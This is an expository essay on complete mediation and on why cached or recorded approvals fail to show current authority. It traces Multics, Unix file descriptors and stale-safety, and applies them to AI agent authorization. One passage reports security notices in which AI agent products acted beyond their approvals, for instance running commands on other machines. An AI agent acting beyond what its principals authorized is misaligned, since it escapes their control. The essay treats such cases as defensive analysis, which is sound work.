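# Complete mediation and cached authorization decisions: why a recorded approval does not show that authority still holds

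## The principle of complete mediation and where it came from

Complete mediation is the computer security principle that a system should check every access to every object against the authority that exists at the moment of access. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), two computer scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), named it in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* as one of eight principles for designing protection mechanisms. They warned about systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check. If someone withdraws permission and the system does not update the remembered result, it keeps acting on permission that no longer exists. The same problem arises outside computers when one person gives permission and someone else acts on it later.

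A payment can serve as the running example. On Monday, a finance manager approves a payment of £40,000 to a supplier. On Wednesday, a clerk or a company program sends the money based on that approval. Most organizations pay their bills in roughly this way. But on Tuesday, the manager may learn that the goods never arrived and withdraw the approval.

A principal is a person, organization or program that holds authority and answers for its use. The company, the manager and the clerk are principals, and the payment program can be one too. Authority is the standing, at a given moment, to perform or permit a particular act. The company gave the manager authority over supplier payments, and this act of giving is a grant. Monday's approval is a further grant because it lets the program make one payment that it could not properly have made on Sunday. The manager's act on Tuesday is a revocation,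 the withdrawal of a grant before it would have ended by itself.

When the manager presses the button on Monday, the company's system checks whether this manager may approve a payment of this size. This is an authorization check. The system then stores the outcome, say as the word "approved" beside the payment order, and the stored word can be used in two ways. It can serve as an approval record, a lasting statement that someone approved something at a certain time, which an auditor may consult next year. It can also serve as a cached decision, the stored result of an earlier check that a system reuses in place of a new one, as it does when it makes the payment on Wednesday. After Tuesday's revocation, the approval record is still true but the cached decision is wrong, and the program will make the payment anyway unless somebody changes the stored word or makes the program look elsewhere.

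### The access matrix and the reference monitor

The problem arose with time-sharing, in which many people used one computer at once through terminals and kept their files on it. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder observed that many of the most widely used commercial batch systems still could not keep a determined user away from anything stored in them. Designers who did want to control sharing first needed a way to state who was allowed to do what.

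Butler Lampson supplied one in *Protection* (1971), and it is still the usual starting point. He described a table, the access matrix, with a row for each party that might act and a column for each protected object. Each cell holds that party's rights over that object, such as "read" or "write". (Lampson's rows belong to "domains", the protected environments in which programs run; here a row can belong to a principal.) After Monday's approval, part of the company's matrix might look like this.

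| | Payment order for £40,000 | Supplier's bank details |
|---|---|---|
| Finance manager | read, approve | read |
| Payment program | read, pay | read |
| Purchasing clerk | read | read, change |

Before the approval, the program's cell under the payment order held only "read". The approval adds "pay", and Tuesday's revocation takes it out again.

Nobody stores such a table whole, because most of its cells would be empty. A system can store each column with its object as an access control list, which records the principals who may use that object and how. Or it can give each principal the contents of its own row as capabilities, which are unforgeable tickets whose possession the system accepts as proof of permission. Saltzer and Schroeder compare the list to a shop clerk's list of credit customers and the ticket to a door key. They add that most real systems use both. A list-based guard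 at the level where people use the system only issues temporary tickets, which faster guards at lower levels accept. Someone then has to keep the tickets consistent with the list.

Let Aₜ[p, o] be the set of rights that principal p has over object o at time t. The subscript is an addition to Lampson's matrix, which changes over time but carries no date. A request by p to do r to o at time t is authorized exactly when r is in Aₜ[p, o]. If the system relies on a check it made at an earlier time s, it has established only that r was in Aₛ[p, o]. The two answers agree if nobody altered the cell between s and t, or if the alterations cancelled out. The earlier check doesn't show whether anybody altered the cell, so the system has to get that information from somewhere else.

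A matrix also cannot block access by itself. James Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), written for the United States Air Force, described a mechanism that could, called the reference monitor. It stands between running programs and everything they might use, and checks each reference against what the user is allowed to do. The study set three requirements for any implementation: programs must not be able to reach an object without invoking the monitor, nobody may be able to tamper with it, and it must be small enough for people to analyze and test completely.

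The simplest example in Saltzer and Schroeder shows how hardware can make a check "always invoked". A descriptor register in the processor holds two numbers, the lowest memory address that the running program may use and the number of locations beyond it. A circuit in the path to memory compares every address with those numbers, so the program cannot read any word without passing this check. A program that could load the register itself would escape the check, so the processor accepts a new value only while a special bit is on. A user program can turn that bit on only with an instruction that simultaneously hands control to the supervisor, the central program of the operating system. The mechanism must also be small enough to inspect line by line, because other methods are unlikely to find a flaw that opens an unwanted path. Ordinary users rarely try to do what they are not allowed to do,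 so such a flaw causes no complaints.

Anderson's three requirements all concern the checker, and none limits the age of the information it consults. A monitor that nobody can avoid, alter or find fault with could still compare each request with last week's matrix. Such a monitor arguably fails the report's own definition, since last week's matrix does not record what the user may do today. But a designer who checked the requirements one at a time would have no particular reason to notice the problem.

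### The wordings of 1974 and 1975

Multics was a time-sharing system that MIT developed with industrial partners. Its designers laid it out between 1964 and 1967, with controlled sharing as a goal from the beginning. *The Multics Virtual Memory* (Bensoussan, Clingen and Daley, 1972) included among its design principles that the system must be able to control access "at each reference" to all the information it held on line. A year later, a draft of *Protection and the Control of Information Sharing in Multics* (Saltzer, 1973) set out nine design principles, the fourth of which required a check for authority on every access to every object. Saltzer admitted that he and his colleagues had articulated some of the nine only in the course of the work, so the principle partly describes what experienced designers found themselves doing.

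The nine principles had become five by the time the paper appeared in print, and Saltzer (1974) worded this one as an instruction: "Check every access to every object for current authority." The tutorial *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* grew out of that article, according to *Security Design Principles* (2012), a retrospective on both works. A draft of the tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder is dated 3 October 1974, about three months after the article came out. The tutorial named the principle "complete mediation" and changed its opening sentence to "Every access to every object must be checked for authority."

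The later sentence omits the word "current", but the rest of its paragraph makes clear that a system can't satisfy the rule by checking each access against an outdated statement of authority. Saltzer and Schroeder ask designers to examine skeptically any proposal to gain speed by remembering the result of a check, and they conclude: "If a change in authority occurs, such remembered results must be systematically updated." This demand is firmer than the one in the 1973 draft, where Saltzer asked only for "careful consideration" of how changes in authority would reach the places where a system kept its remembered decisions, and only for systems "designed to operate continuously".

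The restriction made sense for its time. A machine that shuts down every night loses the decisions in its working memory and has to make them again the next morning, whereas on a machine that never stops, an old decision can survive until someone removes it. Dropping the restriction was still sensible, because the payment program may shut down on Monday and Tuesday nights, but the word "approved" is in permanent storage and is still there on Wednesday.

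The 1974 wording is the better one to keep in mind because it puts the test in a single word, but the 1975 wording also tells the designer what to do about remembered results. Neither came with measurements. Saltzer and Schroeder presented their principles as the product of experience, offered because no complete method existed for building large systems without flaws. They cited penetration exercises on a large number of general-purpose systems, in which users could in every case write programs that obtained information they had no authority to see.

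### What follows from checking every access

Saltzer and Schroeder draw three consequences in the rest of the 1975 paragraph, including the rule about remembered results and the requirement that checks cover initialization, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation.

When a system starts up, the program that loads its access control lists runs before there is anything to check it against. A smaller version of this problem appears in Saltzer and Schroeder's tutorial. In one scheme it describes, every access control list has a higher list that governs who may change it, and the lists form a tree. The designer has to treat the creation of the topmost list as a special case because there is no list above it. Whoever creates that list temporarily has unchecked authority over everything below it.

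Authority granted before a system failure may no longer hold after recovery. When Multics lost service for more than a moment, it required every interactive user to log in again because, Saltzer explained, some might have given up and left their terminals. Restoring a backup can also bring back authority that has since been revoked. If the company's system fails on Wednesday morning and the staff restore Monday night's backup, the restored system will have Monday's approval but not Tuesday's revocation. Checks are needed during shutdown too. A payment system that clears its queue before closing for the night needs to check those payments just as it would during the day.

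Multics applied access checks even to the people and programs that maintained it, which designers are tempted to exempt because they usually have reason to access everything in a system. The processes that made backup copies and ran the printers could access a file only if they were on its access control list, like any other user, so an owner who wanted no printed copies could leave the printer process off the list. Saltzer gave this as an example of complete mediation. He also considered what should happen when a manager with sole control of an important file has had a car accident. He suggested an official "locksmith", an administrator who could open the file in an accountable way. The alternative was to send a programmer into the computer room to patch the data directly, which might leave no trace in any log and would almost certainly encourage sloppy habits.

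Complete mediation also requires a foolproof method of identifying the source of every request. A check compares a request with someone's authority, so it can be no more reliable than the system's knowledge of who made the request. Multics gave each running process an identifier that the process could not forge, and assigned it only after a person had supplied a password. The password requirement applied even to batch jobs, which at the time arrived as decks of punched cards. Multics did not accept a name punched on a card as proof of identity, so operators read each deck into storage and held it there until someone whose identity the system had already verified asked for the job to run.

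An identifier must also keep referring to the same person or object over time. Multics never gave a departed user's name to a newcomer, because the old name might still be on access control lists. A new Jones would have inherited whatever other users had granted to the old one. Administrators could in principle have searched every list and deleted the name, but Saltzer and his colleagues thought that administrators should not routinely "paw through" everyone's directories. Saltzer and Schroeder likewise require that a system never reuse the identifiers that label stored objects. If the company's "finance manager" is a single shared login that passes from one employee to the next, the payment program cannot distinguish an approval by the present manager from one by a predecessor who left in the spring.

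### How Multics remembered decisions and kept them current

It would have been impractical for the founders to forbid remembered decisions altogether, because consulting an access control list took some work. In Multics the unit of storage and protection was the segment, a named block of data or program of up to 262,144 words, and each segment had its own list. A user's identifier had three parts, the person, the project and a private compartment, as in "Jones.Inventory.a", and an entry on the list could leave any part open. The entry "\*.Inventory.\*" admitted everybody on the inventory project. A more specific entry, "Smith.Inventory.\*" with no rights attached, shut Smith out while the rest of the project could still read and write. The system kept specific entries ahead of general ones and applied the first that matched.

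A program refers to memory at almost every instruction, so searching the access control list before each reference would have made the machine very slow or even useless. Saltzer and Schroeder describe a hypothetical machine that makes this check every time. For each reference, it must examine a pointer, then search the list, and only then access memory. Multics instead had software interpret the list and hardware enforce a copy of the result. The copy was a descriptor, a protected entry that gives the segment's location and a few bits for the permitted modes of use. Saltzer's account adds the back-pointer, a link from the segment to each descriptor made for it.

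1. Jones's process refers to a segment for the first time. It has no usable descriptor for the segment, so the hardware hands control to the supervisor.
2. The supervisor searches the segment's access control list for the first entry that matches Jones's identifier, and finds there, say, permission to read and write.
3. The supervisor writes a descriptor with those permissions for Jones's process, and it keeps a back-pointer so that it can find this descriptor again.
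4. From then on the hardware tests every reference by Jones's process against the descriptor. The list plays no part, and the test costs next to nothing.
5. The owner of the segment removes Jones from the list. The supervisor follows the back-pointers to every descriptor that came from this list, and changes them all. Jones's next attempt to read or write fails.

The access control list remains the source, and the descriptors are fast copies of it. Step 4 checks every access to every object. The check uses a cached decision, but that decision stays consistent with the list because step 5 is part of changing the list. The owner does not need to know who holds a descriptor, and Jones's process does not need to check whether its access has changed. In the 1973 draft, Saltzer listed the "ability to allow or revoke access with immediate effect" among the features of Multics that he believed to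 be new.

The Multics designers wanted to avoid two problems with file sharing in CTSS, an older MIT system. CTSS users shared a file by letting others place a link to it in their own directories, and the link itself granted access. Removing a link required modifying the other user's directory, and finding out who could reach a file required searching every directory in the system. Multics kept links as a naming convenience, but they no longer granted any access.

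The 1975 tutorial also describes a design that stores decisions without keeping them current. To speed up their hypothetical machine, Saltzer and Schroeder give each pointer a hidden "shadow" register. The first use of the pointer triggers a search of the access control list and loads the resulting permissions into the register, and later uses go straight to the register. The design has no back-pointers, so if the owner then changes the list, permissions already loaded into the shadow registers of running processors stay as they were. Saltzer and Schroeder call this a "minor change" in how revocation works. Their repair, given in a parenthesis, is to clear all the shadow registers of all processors and restart any list search that is under way. The next use of an empty register then triggers a new search. This needs no record of who holds which copy, but one revocation forces every process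 on the machine to search the lists again, whereas Multics's back-pointers lead only to the copies affected by the change.

"Minor" is probably a fair word for the machine they had in mind, where a permission in a shadow register never reaches permanent storage, though it may seem surprising after their advice to update remembered results systematically. It would not be a fair word for the problem with "approved" written beside a payment order, because nothing clears that record.

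The founders allowed caching on the condition that every change in authority reach every copy. That condition is hard to meet, as an idea the Multics designers gave up shows. They had considered letting a file's owner attach a small program, a "trap", to an entry on the access control list. The system would run the trap before granting access, and the trap could impose any condition the owner liked. Saltzer's examples are admitting people only during certain hours, or only after another logged-in user gives an OK. One of several objections was that a trap written by one user might misuse another user's files. Another was that running the trap on every reference would add too much overhead, while running it only when the user first opened the file would violate complete mediation and make revocation difficult.

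Multics also consulted its ordinary access control lists only on first use, but these seem to differ from traps in what can change the result afterwards. The result from an ordinary list changes only when somebody edits the list, and the supervisor carries out the edit and can follow the back-pointers as it does so. The result from a trap can change because the clock has reached five, or because the colleague who said yes has changed their mind. Neither event changes the list, so neither triggers an update. The manager's approval of the £40,000 is the same kind of permission. It rests on a person's judgment at one moment, and if the manager has a change of mind on Tuesday and emails the purchasing department, no mechanism that watches the payment system's own tables will detect it.

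### Bypass and staleness

There are therefore two ways to break the rule. In a bypass, an act takes effect through a path that has no check, as when a clerk with the password to the company's bank account enters the transfer by hand and never opens the payment system. In a stale decision, the system checks against authority as it stood at some earlier time, as when the program finds the word "approved", which was correct on Monday, and pays on Wednesday despite Tuesday's revocation.

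Bypass and staleness need different remedies. A designer fixes a bypass by closing the open path or putting a checker across it, and Anderson's demand that programs always invoke the monitor addresses this fault. Extra checks do not fix staleness if they consult the same old copy, as when the company's program rereads the word "approved" before paying. Fixing staleness requires either a way for the revocation to reach the copy, as with the back-pointers, or a fresh look at the source. The two faults also look different in a log. A bypass appears as a payment with no check beside it, which an attentive auditor can spot. A stale payment appears with a favorable check, so the auditor has to compare the time of the check with the history of the authority to see anything wrong.

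Stale approvals also undermine another of the eight principles, fail-safe defaults, under which Saltzer and Schroeder advise designers to deny access unless it is explicitly granted. A mistake in such a system tends to shut out somebody who should have access, and that person complains, so the staff correct it. If the system instead allows access by default and lists exclusions, a mistake tends to let in somebody who should be kept out, and nobody complains. Caching an approval turns the first kind of system into the second. Once the payment program has stored the approval, it pays by default unless a revocation arrives. If the revocation is lost, the payment goes out and everything looks normal. A cached refusal does far less harm, because the supplier will telephone to ask about the invoice.

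Saltzer and Schroeder said that their principles were not absolute rules and "serve best as warnings". They called a violation "a symptom of potential trouble" and said that someone should then review the design to make sure that the trouble is either accounted for or unimportant. They were also willing to leave part of the protection to means outside the computer, such as contracts and barbed wire. This standard is modest, but it requires anyone who proposes to remember a decision to justify doing so. The company may let its payment program rely on Monday's stored approval if someone has established how a withdrawal of that approval on Tuesday would reach the program, or has good grounds for thinking that the company would recover £40,000 sent in error.

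## What a recorded approval shows and what it does not

The approval record is genuine and shows that the manager approved the £40,000 payment on Monday. It is weak support for making the payment on Wednesday, because it does not show that the authority still held that day.

1. On Monday, the system records that the manager has approved the payment.
2. On Tuesday, the manager either withdraws the approval or leaves it alone.
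3. Neither choice alters Monday's record, so on Wednesday it reads the same in both cases.
4. A rule that looks only at the record must therefore give the same answer in both cases.
5. The right answer differs. The program should pay if the manager left the approval alone and should not pay if she withdrew it.

So every such rule is wrong in one of the two cases. "Always pay" sends money even after the manager has withdrawn her approval, and "always refuse" leaves an honest supplier unpaid. Reading the record more carefully doesn't help. A digital signature can show that nobody has altered it since Monday, but the manager can change her mind without altering it.

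The same point holds for probabilities. Take the approvals that managers gave on Monday, and let H mean that an approval still holds on Wednesday, W that a manager has withdrawn it, and R that Monday's record exists. Bayes' rule, which governs how evidence changes odds, gives:

P(H | R) / P(W | R) = [P(R | H) / P(R | W)] × [P(H) / P(W)]

The record exists whether or not a manager later withdrew the approval, so P(R | H) and P(R | W) both equal 1, and the fraction in the first square brackets is 1. Reading the record therefore leaves the odds unchanged. They depend only on how often managers at this company withdraw approvals.

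### Live registers and historical records

Step 3 is a claim about how the company keeps its records, and the company can make it false by keeping a register of approvals in force and changing the entry at every withdrawal. On Wednesday, the register would then read "approved" in one case and "withdrawn" in the other.

How much a reader can learn from the register depends on how reliably staff update it. If managers withdraw one approval in ten, the odds that an approval still holds are 9 to 1. If staff fail to record one withdrawal in a thousand, an entry that reads "approved" raises those odds to 9,000 to 1. If they fail to record half, it raises them only to 18 to 1. This is why Saltzer and Schroeder's demand for systematic updating matters.

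An auditor, by contrast, needs a historical record that still shows Monday's approval even if it was withdrawn on Tuesday. One log can show both past approvals and current authority if nobody edits old entries and every withdrawal is added as a new one. *Mandato* (2026), a design for controlling the actions of AI agents through signed mandates, works this way. A principal revokes a mandate by a signed act, which the system adds to its log and sends to the places where it enforces decisions. Anyone who wants to know what is in force now has to read the log to its end. A copy of Monday's entry attached to an invoice shows only that the approval was given on Monday.

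Reading the log to the end is enough only if the log is complete. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, distinguishes completeness from integrity, the assurance that nobody has tampered with the entries. Signatures and similar devices protect existing entries, but they cannot reveal an event that nobody recorded. A reader can conclude from a log that no withdrawal took place only with evidence that any withdrawal would have appeared there. The log must also be recent, so a *Mandato* checkpoint refuses to act when its revocation information is older than a set limit.

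### Four variants of the payment

Withdrawal is only one way Wednesday's payment can lack authority. Monday's record is the same in every row of the table.

| What happens | What has changed since Monday | Where the fault would show | Type of fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| The manager withdraws the approval | The grant | Register of approvals | Loss of authority over time |
| The supplier's bank details change | A premise of the approval | Supplier file | Loss of authority over time |
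| The manager loses her signing power | The approver's own authority | Register of signing powers | Loss over time, if the company's rules make it one |
| The program pays £44,000 | Nothing | Comparison of the payment with the approval | Mismatch from the start |

When the bank details change, nobody has withdrawn the approval, and the register still shows it as live. But the manager approved the payment on the premise that the account on file belonged to the supplier. If a fraudster has since persuaded the purchasing clerk to enter a different account, that premise is now false. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, treats facts stated in the request itself, such as its target, as part of the binding between the approval and the act, and outside facts assumed in the decision as premises. If Monday's approval had named the old account number, a payment to the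 new account would therefore fail simply because the approval never covered it.

A premise can also fail through events that nobody at the company controls. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, gives the example of a trading program that passed its tests on certain assumptions about market volatility. The system numbers each state of the program's authority. It approves an order under state 41 and places it in a queue. Before the order goes out, new evidence reduces the program's trading limit, which moves the system to state 42. The approval is now obsolete, even though nobody has edited a policy. The old test results may be authentic, but they no longer apply to the current market. The example is hypothetical, but it shows that watching only for withdrawals of authority would not be enough.

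Whether the manager's loss of signing power voids her earlier approval depends on the company's rules. The company may treat the approval as its own act, which was complete on Monday because the person performing it was then entitled to do so. On that view a retirement on Tuesday changes nothing, and most companies would probably find it very inconvenient if every departure undid a week of approvals. Or the rules may require the approver to hold signing power until the money leaves, which looks wise if the company removed her for colluding with the supplier. The record cannot settle which rule applies. (The law adds a complication, since it sometimes protects outsiders who relied on authority that had ended.)

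The £44,000 payment, by contrast, would have been just as wrong five minutes after the approval, when every fact was fresh. A program that checks only whether this supplier has a live approval will find one, even if it checks again at the last moment. Santos-Grueiro's equivalent is a request to change ticket 99 when the only approval covers ticket 42.

Mismatches of this sort are common enough to deserve their own check. Santos-Grueiro examined 17 published notices of security faults, all since fixed, in three AI agent products. In 12 of them, the product did something the approval had never covered, such as running a command on a different machine, so rechecking whether the approval was still in force would have found nothing wrong. In the other five, an approval survived a change, such as someone rewriting the approved script. These figures don't show how often either fault occurs in general,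 because 13 of the 17 notices concern a single product and Santos-Grueiro claims no general rate.

Since the facts sit in different registers, a program might check each register and pay if every answer is favorable. That can fail too. Suppose Monday's approval was for payment to the old account and remains live. On Tuesday the bank details change, and a second manager approves payment to the new account, then withdraws that approval. On Wednesday the program finds a live approval, which is Monday's, and an approval that matches the current bank details, which is Tuesday's. Both findings are true, but no live approval covers payment to the new account. Santos-Grueiro calls this evidence pooling and requires that a single approval satisfy every condition. So far the fault has appeared only in cases constructed to show it. *Enforcing Safety and Consistency Constraints in Policy-Based Authorization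 Systems* reaches a compatible result, that the most intuitive notion of consistency for the facts behind a decision fails, in some circumstances, to give basic safety guarantees.

### The odds that an old approval still holds

The general rate of withdrawal helps estimate whether an approval still holds, and for a recent approval that estimate may be all a decision needs. As an illustration, if each of a company's approvals has the same 2% chance of lapsing every week, independently of the others, an approval survives t weeks with probability 0.98ᵗ. After one day (t = 1/7), about 0.29% of approvals have lapsed, and after half a year (t = 26), about 41% have. The records of day-old and half-year-old approvals may be identical except for their dates.

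Under these assumptions, someone who always acts within a day of an approval will hardly ever act on one that no longer holds. That may be why a recorded approval feels like proof of authority. Relying on the record leads to errors much more often when the approval is months old, but the wording of the record is the same in both cases.

The assumptions can fail in several ways. The lapse rate may not be constant, since managers are more likely to withdraw an approval in the week when the goods arrive or fail to arrive. Approvals may also differ from one another. If half of them lapse at 4% a week and the other half never lapse, the average in the first week is still 2%, but about 67% survive half a year because the average rate falls as the less durable approvals lapse. Lapses may not be independent either. When a company discovers that a supplier is fraudulent, every outstanding approval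 for that supplier may end at once, and an average taken over several years is little use to a clerk paying invoices that day.

The approvals people try to use may also not be typical. A supplier whose goods the company has rejected has good reason to press for quick payment, so withdrawn approvals may be more common among urgent requests than among approvals as a whole.

A payment with a recorded approval is more likely to have authority than one without, because the record is good evidence that somebody approved it. Suppose that of 100 payment orders, 20 never had an approval, 78 have one that still holds, and two had one that a manager has withdrawn. A clerk who picks an order at random has a 78% chance of picking one with authority. If the clerk picks only from orders with an approval record, the chance rises to 97.5%. The whole gain comes from excluding the 20 orders that nobody approved.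 Among the other 80, the odds that an approval still holds are 39 to 1 both before and after the clerk looks at the records, so the record is no evidence against a later withdrawal.

### Irrevocable grants and the regress objection

Some grants are meant to be irrevocable. For example, a supplier may refuse to ship expensive goods unless the buyer gives up the right to cancel payment. If the manager cannot withdraw a grant, step 2 of the argument fails, and an old record may be enough to show that the grant has not been withdrawn. Designers sometimes create such grants deliberately and keep them short-lived. In one of Santos-Grueiro's designs, an approval service issues a single-use permission for one exact act that can remain usable until it expires, even if someone revokes the approval behind it.

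The objection holds for irrevocable grants, but only if the record shows that the grant was irrevocable and that the person who gave it had the power to make it so. Even an irrevocable approval of £40,000 doesn't cover £44,000. A grant also isn't irrevocable merely because the system offers no way to revoke it. Saltzer and Schroeder describe a user, Doe, who lets Smith read a block of data and then realizes that it contains confidential information. In a simple capability system, Doe cannot disable the copy of the ticket that Smith has stored, so Smith can still read the data even though Doe no longer permits it.

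*Delegation Rights* (2026), which discusses AI agents acting inside their users' accounts, proposes a stricter rule. Delegation is valid only while authorization continues, and without effective revocation it would begin to resemble a transfer of the account. The paper proposes this rule for one kind of delegation, and the supplier's case suggests that it would be too strict in general. Still, a principal who makes an irrevocable grant gives away part of the control that delegation normally leaves them.

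A more troublesome objection is that the register of current approvals is itself a record. Somebody last changed it in the past, so the five steps seem to apply to it too. The same would be true of a second register that confirmed the first, and so on without end.

The regress stops if the company has an authoritative source, a register whose entries create the facts they describe. Suppose the company's rule is that an approval stands until a manager withdraws it by changing its entry. Changing the entry is then the withdrawal itself, so the entry cannot be out of date. Every other record of the approval, whether in the payment program's memory or on a printed page, is a copy and can be out of date. Multics worked this way. An owner revoked access by editing the access control list, and the system used back-pointers to update the copies.

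Under such a rule, a manager who telephones the clerk on Tuesday to say "don't pay" has not yet withdrawn anything, and a company may reasonably dislike that result. An entry also cannot settle some facts, such as who owns a bank account or whether the goods have arrived. Krishnan, Niu and colleagues (2008), in *Stale-Safe Security Properties for Group-Based Secure Information Sharing*, acknowledge in a footnote that if a company dismisses an employee and enters the dismissal late, even the authoritative source is wrong for a while. They set that delay aside and study only the delay between the source and its copies. So the reply to the regress objection works for facts that the company can establish by making an entry. For facts in the outside world, a register can contain only what someone has found out, and the company can at best shorten the delay before a change is entered.

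### Stale-safety

Copies of the authoritative source are unavoidable in any system spread over several machines, because changes take time to reach every machine. Krishnan and colleagues therefore ask which uses of old information are acceptable. In their example, members of a group share encrypted documents that they can read without a network connection. A central server holds the authoritative membership records, and each member's machine keeps a copy that it must refresh after a set number of uses. If an administrator removes a member just after a refresh, that member's machine will keep opening documents until the next refresh.

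They define a weak and a strong form of stale-safety. Both start from a request, a later performance of the requested act, and refreshes that may fall before or between them. Two conditions do most of the work:

- φ₁: the last refresh before the request showed that the act was authorized, and so did any refresh since the request.
- φ₂: at least one refresh has taken place since the request, and every refresh since the request showed that the act was authorized.

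Both conditions also require that the machine has not already performed the act since the request. The definitions are then short:

- Weak stale-safety: □(perform → (φ₁ ∨ φ₂))
- Strong stale-safety: □(perform → φ₂)

The box means "at all times" and ∨ means "or". A machine is weakly stale-safe if φ₁ or φ₂ holds whenever it performs an act, and strongly stale-safe if φ₂ holds every time.

Suppose the payment program refreshes its copy of the approvals on Monday evening, and a clerk requests the payment on Wednesday. φ₁ holds, so the weak form allows the payment despite Tuesday's withdrawal. The strong form makes the program refresh after the clerk's request, which picks up the withdrawal. Krishnan and colleagues also define "timely" versions of both forms, which limit how old the refresh and the request may be when the act happens. If the refresh could be at most one day old, even the weak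 form would block Wednesday's payment if it relied on Monday evening's copy.

The weak form lets the mistaken payment through, but it rules out the worse fault of acting on authority that no refresh has ever confirmed. Suppose someone adds a document to the group after a member's last refresh. Her machine's copy still lists her as a member, so an ordinary check would let her open the document. But the administrator may have removed her before the document was added, and she would then learn something she was never entitled to know. That does more harm than letting her reopen a document she could already read last week. To meet the weak form, the machine checks whether the document was added after its own last refresh and, if so, contacts the server before opening it.

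For reading, Krishnan and colleagues see the choice between the two forms as a trade-off between security and the convenience of working offline. They think the weak form is risky for actions that change something, because other people may rely on an unauthorized change before anyone can undo it. By that reasoning, a payment program needs the strong form and must refuse to pay when it cannot reach the register. Even the strong form does not guarantee that authority still exists when the money leaves, because the manager can withdraw her approval between the refresh and the payment.

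### What historical records are good for

An auditor reviewing the payment next year can use old records to determine whether it had authority on Wednesday. The auditor needs the records of Monday's approval, Tuesday's withdrawal and the time of the payment. With only Monday's record, the auditor, like the payment program, could not tell whether the approval still held on Wednesday.

Zhao works through such an audit with records invented for teaching. A firm claims that a person approves every external email that its AI agent sends. Zhao first makes this claim checkable by specifying the policy, the period, the records needed and who writes them. Under the policy, each external email with an attachment must be covered by a grant that names the recipient and the attachment and that a person approved beforehand. The auditor then compares the agent's log with the logs of the mail gateway and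 the server that issues grants.

For one email, all three logs agree and the email met the policy. For a second, the agent's log contains a confirmation from its chat window, but the server's log has no matching grant. If the server's log is complete for the period, that email contradicts the firm's claim. The confirmation is evidence only that the chat window logged a confirmation under a particular user's account. For a third email, the server's log is missing, so the auditor cannot reach a verdict. The logs do not show what the person who approved an email understood or intended in any of these cases.

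Records also make people answerable for how they use authority. Saltzer and Schroeder mention organizations where a manager must get the key from a security office to open an employee's locked cabinet, and doing so leaves an entry in a logbook. *Delegation Rights* calls for users to have logs of what an agent did in their accounts, when, and under what authorization. Adding new entries without erasing old ones preserves earlier decisions when people change their minds. Under *Mandato*, a principal can later approve an action that the system had refused or referred to a person, and the log then shows both the original decision and the later approval.

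Some people have suggested that a reliable record of violations could replace elaborate mechanisms to prevent them. Saltzer and Schroeder illustrate the idea with an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet. A thief can get in easily, but only by damaging the cabinet, so the next user will know. This works when someone can still limit the harm after discovering the violation, as when an army learns that the enemy has its plan and draws up another. Saltzer and Schroeder note that computer systems rarely rely on this approach, because a clever attacker can undo the damage and erase the record. A good record of Wednesday's payment can show that the money went out after the withdrawal and help the company reclaim the £40,000, if the supplier still has it.

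## The gap between the check and the act

A program can check the register of approvals immediately before paying and still pay without authority. For example, the finance manager might withdraw her approval on Wednesday morning, after the program has checked the register but before it makes the payment.

1. At 10:00:00, the program looks up the payment order in the register and finds a live approval.
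2. At 10:00:01, the manager withdraws the approval, and the register changes at once.
3. At 10:00:02, the program sends the £40,000, relying on what it read two seconds earlier.

The register was correct throughout, and the program did consult it. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use failure, in which a system checks a fact, the fact changes, and the system then acts on the old result. A payment made on Wednesday under an approval withdrawn on Tuesday has the same form, with two days between the check and the act instead of two seconds.

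Complete mediation requires a check at the moment of access, and the timeline shows that this moment needs a more exact definition. Hardware checks a single memory reference as it happens, but a payment takes several steps. The step that matters is the commit point, the last moment at which a system can still withhold an act's effect. If the company's bank accepts cancellations until five o'clock, the commit point is five o'clock, and the company has seven more hours in which withdrawing approval can still stop the payment. According to Saltzer and Schroeder, designers who want to keep a permission reversible usually delay authorization until the last possible moment, and an access control list does this by adding a check at that point.

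### Open files in Unix

Unix, the family of operating systems that includes Linux, checks permission when a program opens a file, which the program must do before using it. If the check succeeds, the program receives a file descriptor, which *open(2)* in the Linux man-pages defines as a small number that points into the process's table of open files. The program presents this number with every later read or write.

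1. At 9:00, Jones's program opens the file for reading and writing. The system checks the file's permissions and returns a descriptor.
2. At 9:05, the owner removes Jones's permission, using a call named chmod.
3. At 9:06, Jones starts a second program that tries to open the same file. The system refuses.
4. At 9:07, the first program writes to the file through its descriptor. The system confirms that the program opened the file for writing, and carries out the write.

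The first program can keep writing until it closes the file or stops running, which on a server may take months. Its descriptor is a cached decision. Multics updated such copies when an owner revoked access, but Unix does not. The descriptor can outlast the program that obtained it, because by default it stays open when a process replaces its program with another, and a process can also send it to a different process. It still works after the file's name is deleted.

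This behavior is deliberate. POSIX, the standard for Unix-like systems, once contained a sentence letting each system decide how a permission change affected files already open. In *chmod() should have no effect on open file descriptors*, Cragun (2010) objected that this made no sense, because conforming systems determine permission when they create a descriptor, not when a program uses it. He also pointed out that the standard lists no "permission denied" error for reading or writing. The standard's maintainers accepted his proposal to delete the sentence. In the current edition, The Open Group (2024) notes that changing permissions could invalidate open descriptors on some file systems, but not in a conforming environment.

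Descriptors do protect programs against another kind of change. A program with special privileges that handles files for ordinary users could first check whether the user may write to a named file, and then open the file by name. The manual page that Debian distributes for the checking call has a warning that this creates a security hole, because the user may interfere in the short interval before the file opens. For example, the user could make the name refer to the system's password file. A safer program takes on the user's identity and opens the file directly, so that one call both checks permission and opens the file. From then on the descriptor refers to the same file, whatever anyone does to the name.

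A descriptor fixes which file a program will use, but it also preserves a permission decision that may become outdated. POSIX lets a program separate these two effects in one case. A variant of chmod takes a descriptor for a directory and changes the permissions of a file inside it, which guarantees that the file is in the intended directory. On each call, the system checks the directory's current search permission, unless the program opened the directory in a special search mode, in which case the system relies on the check it made at opening.

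### Withdrawal during use

Saltzer and Schroeder describe the dilemma of revoking access to a file while someone is using it. Letting the user finish may be unacceptable if the owner has just realized that the file contains sensitive data, but cutting the user off immediately may severely disrupt their work. They offer no general answer, but conclude that provisions for changing permissions during use matter at least as much as provisions for stating them initially.

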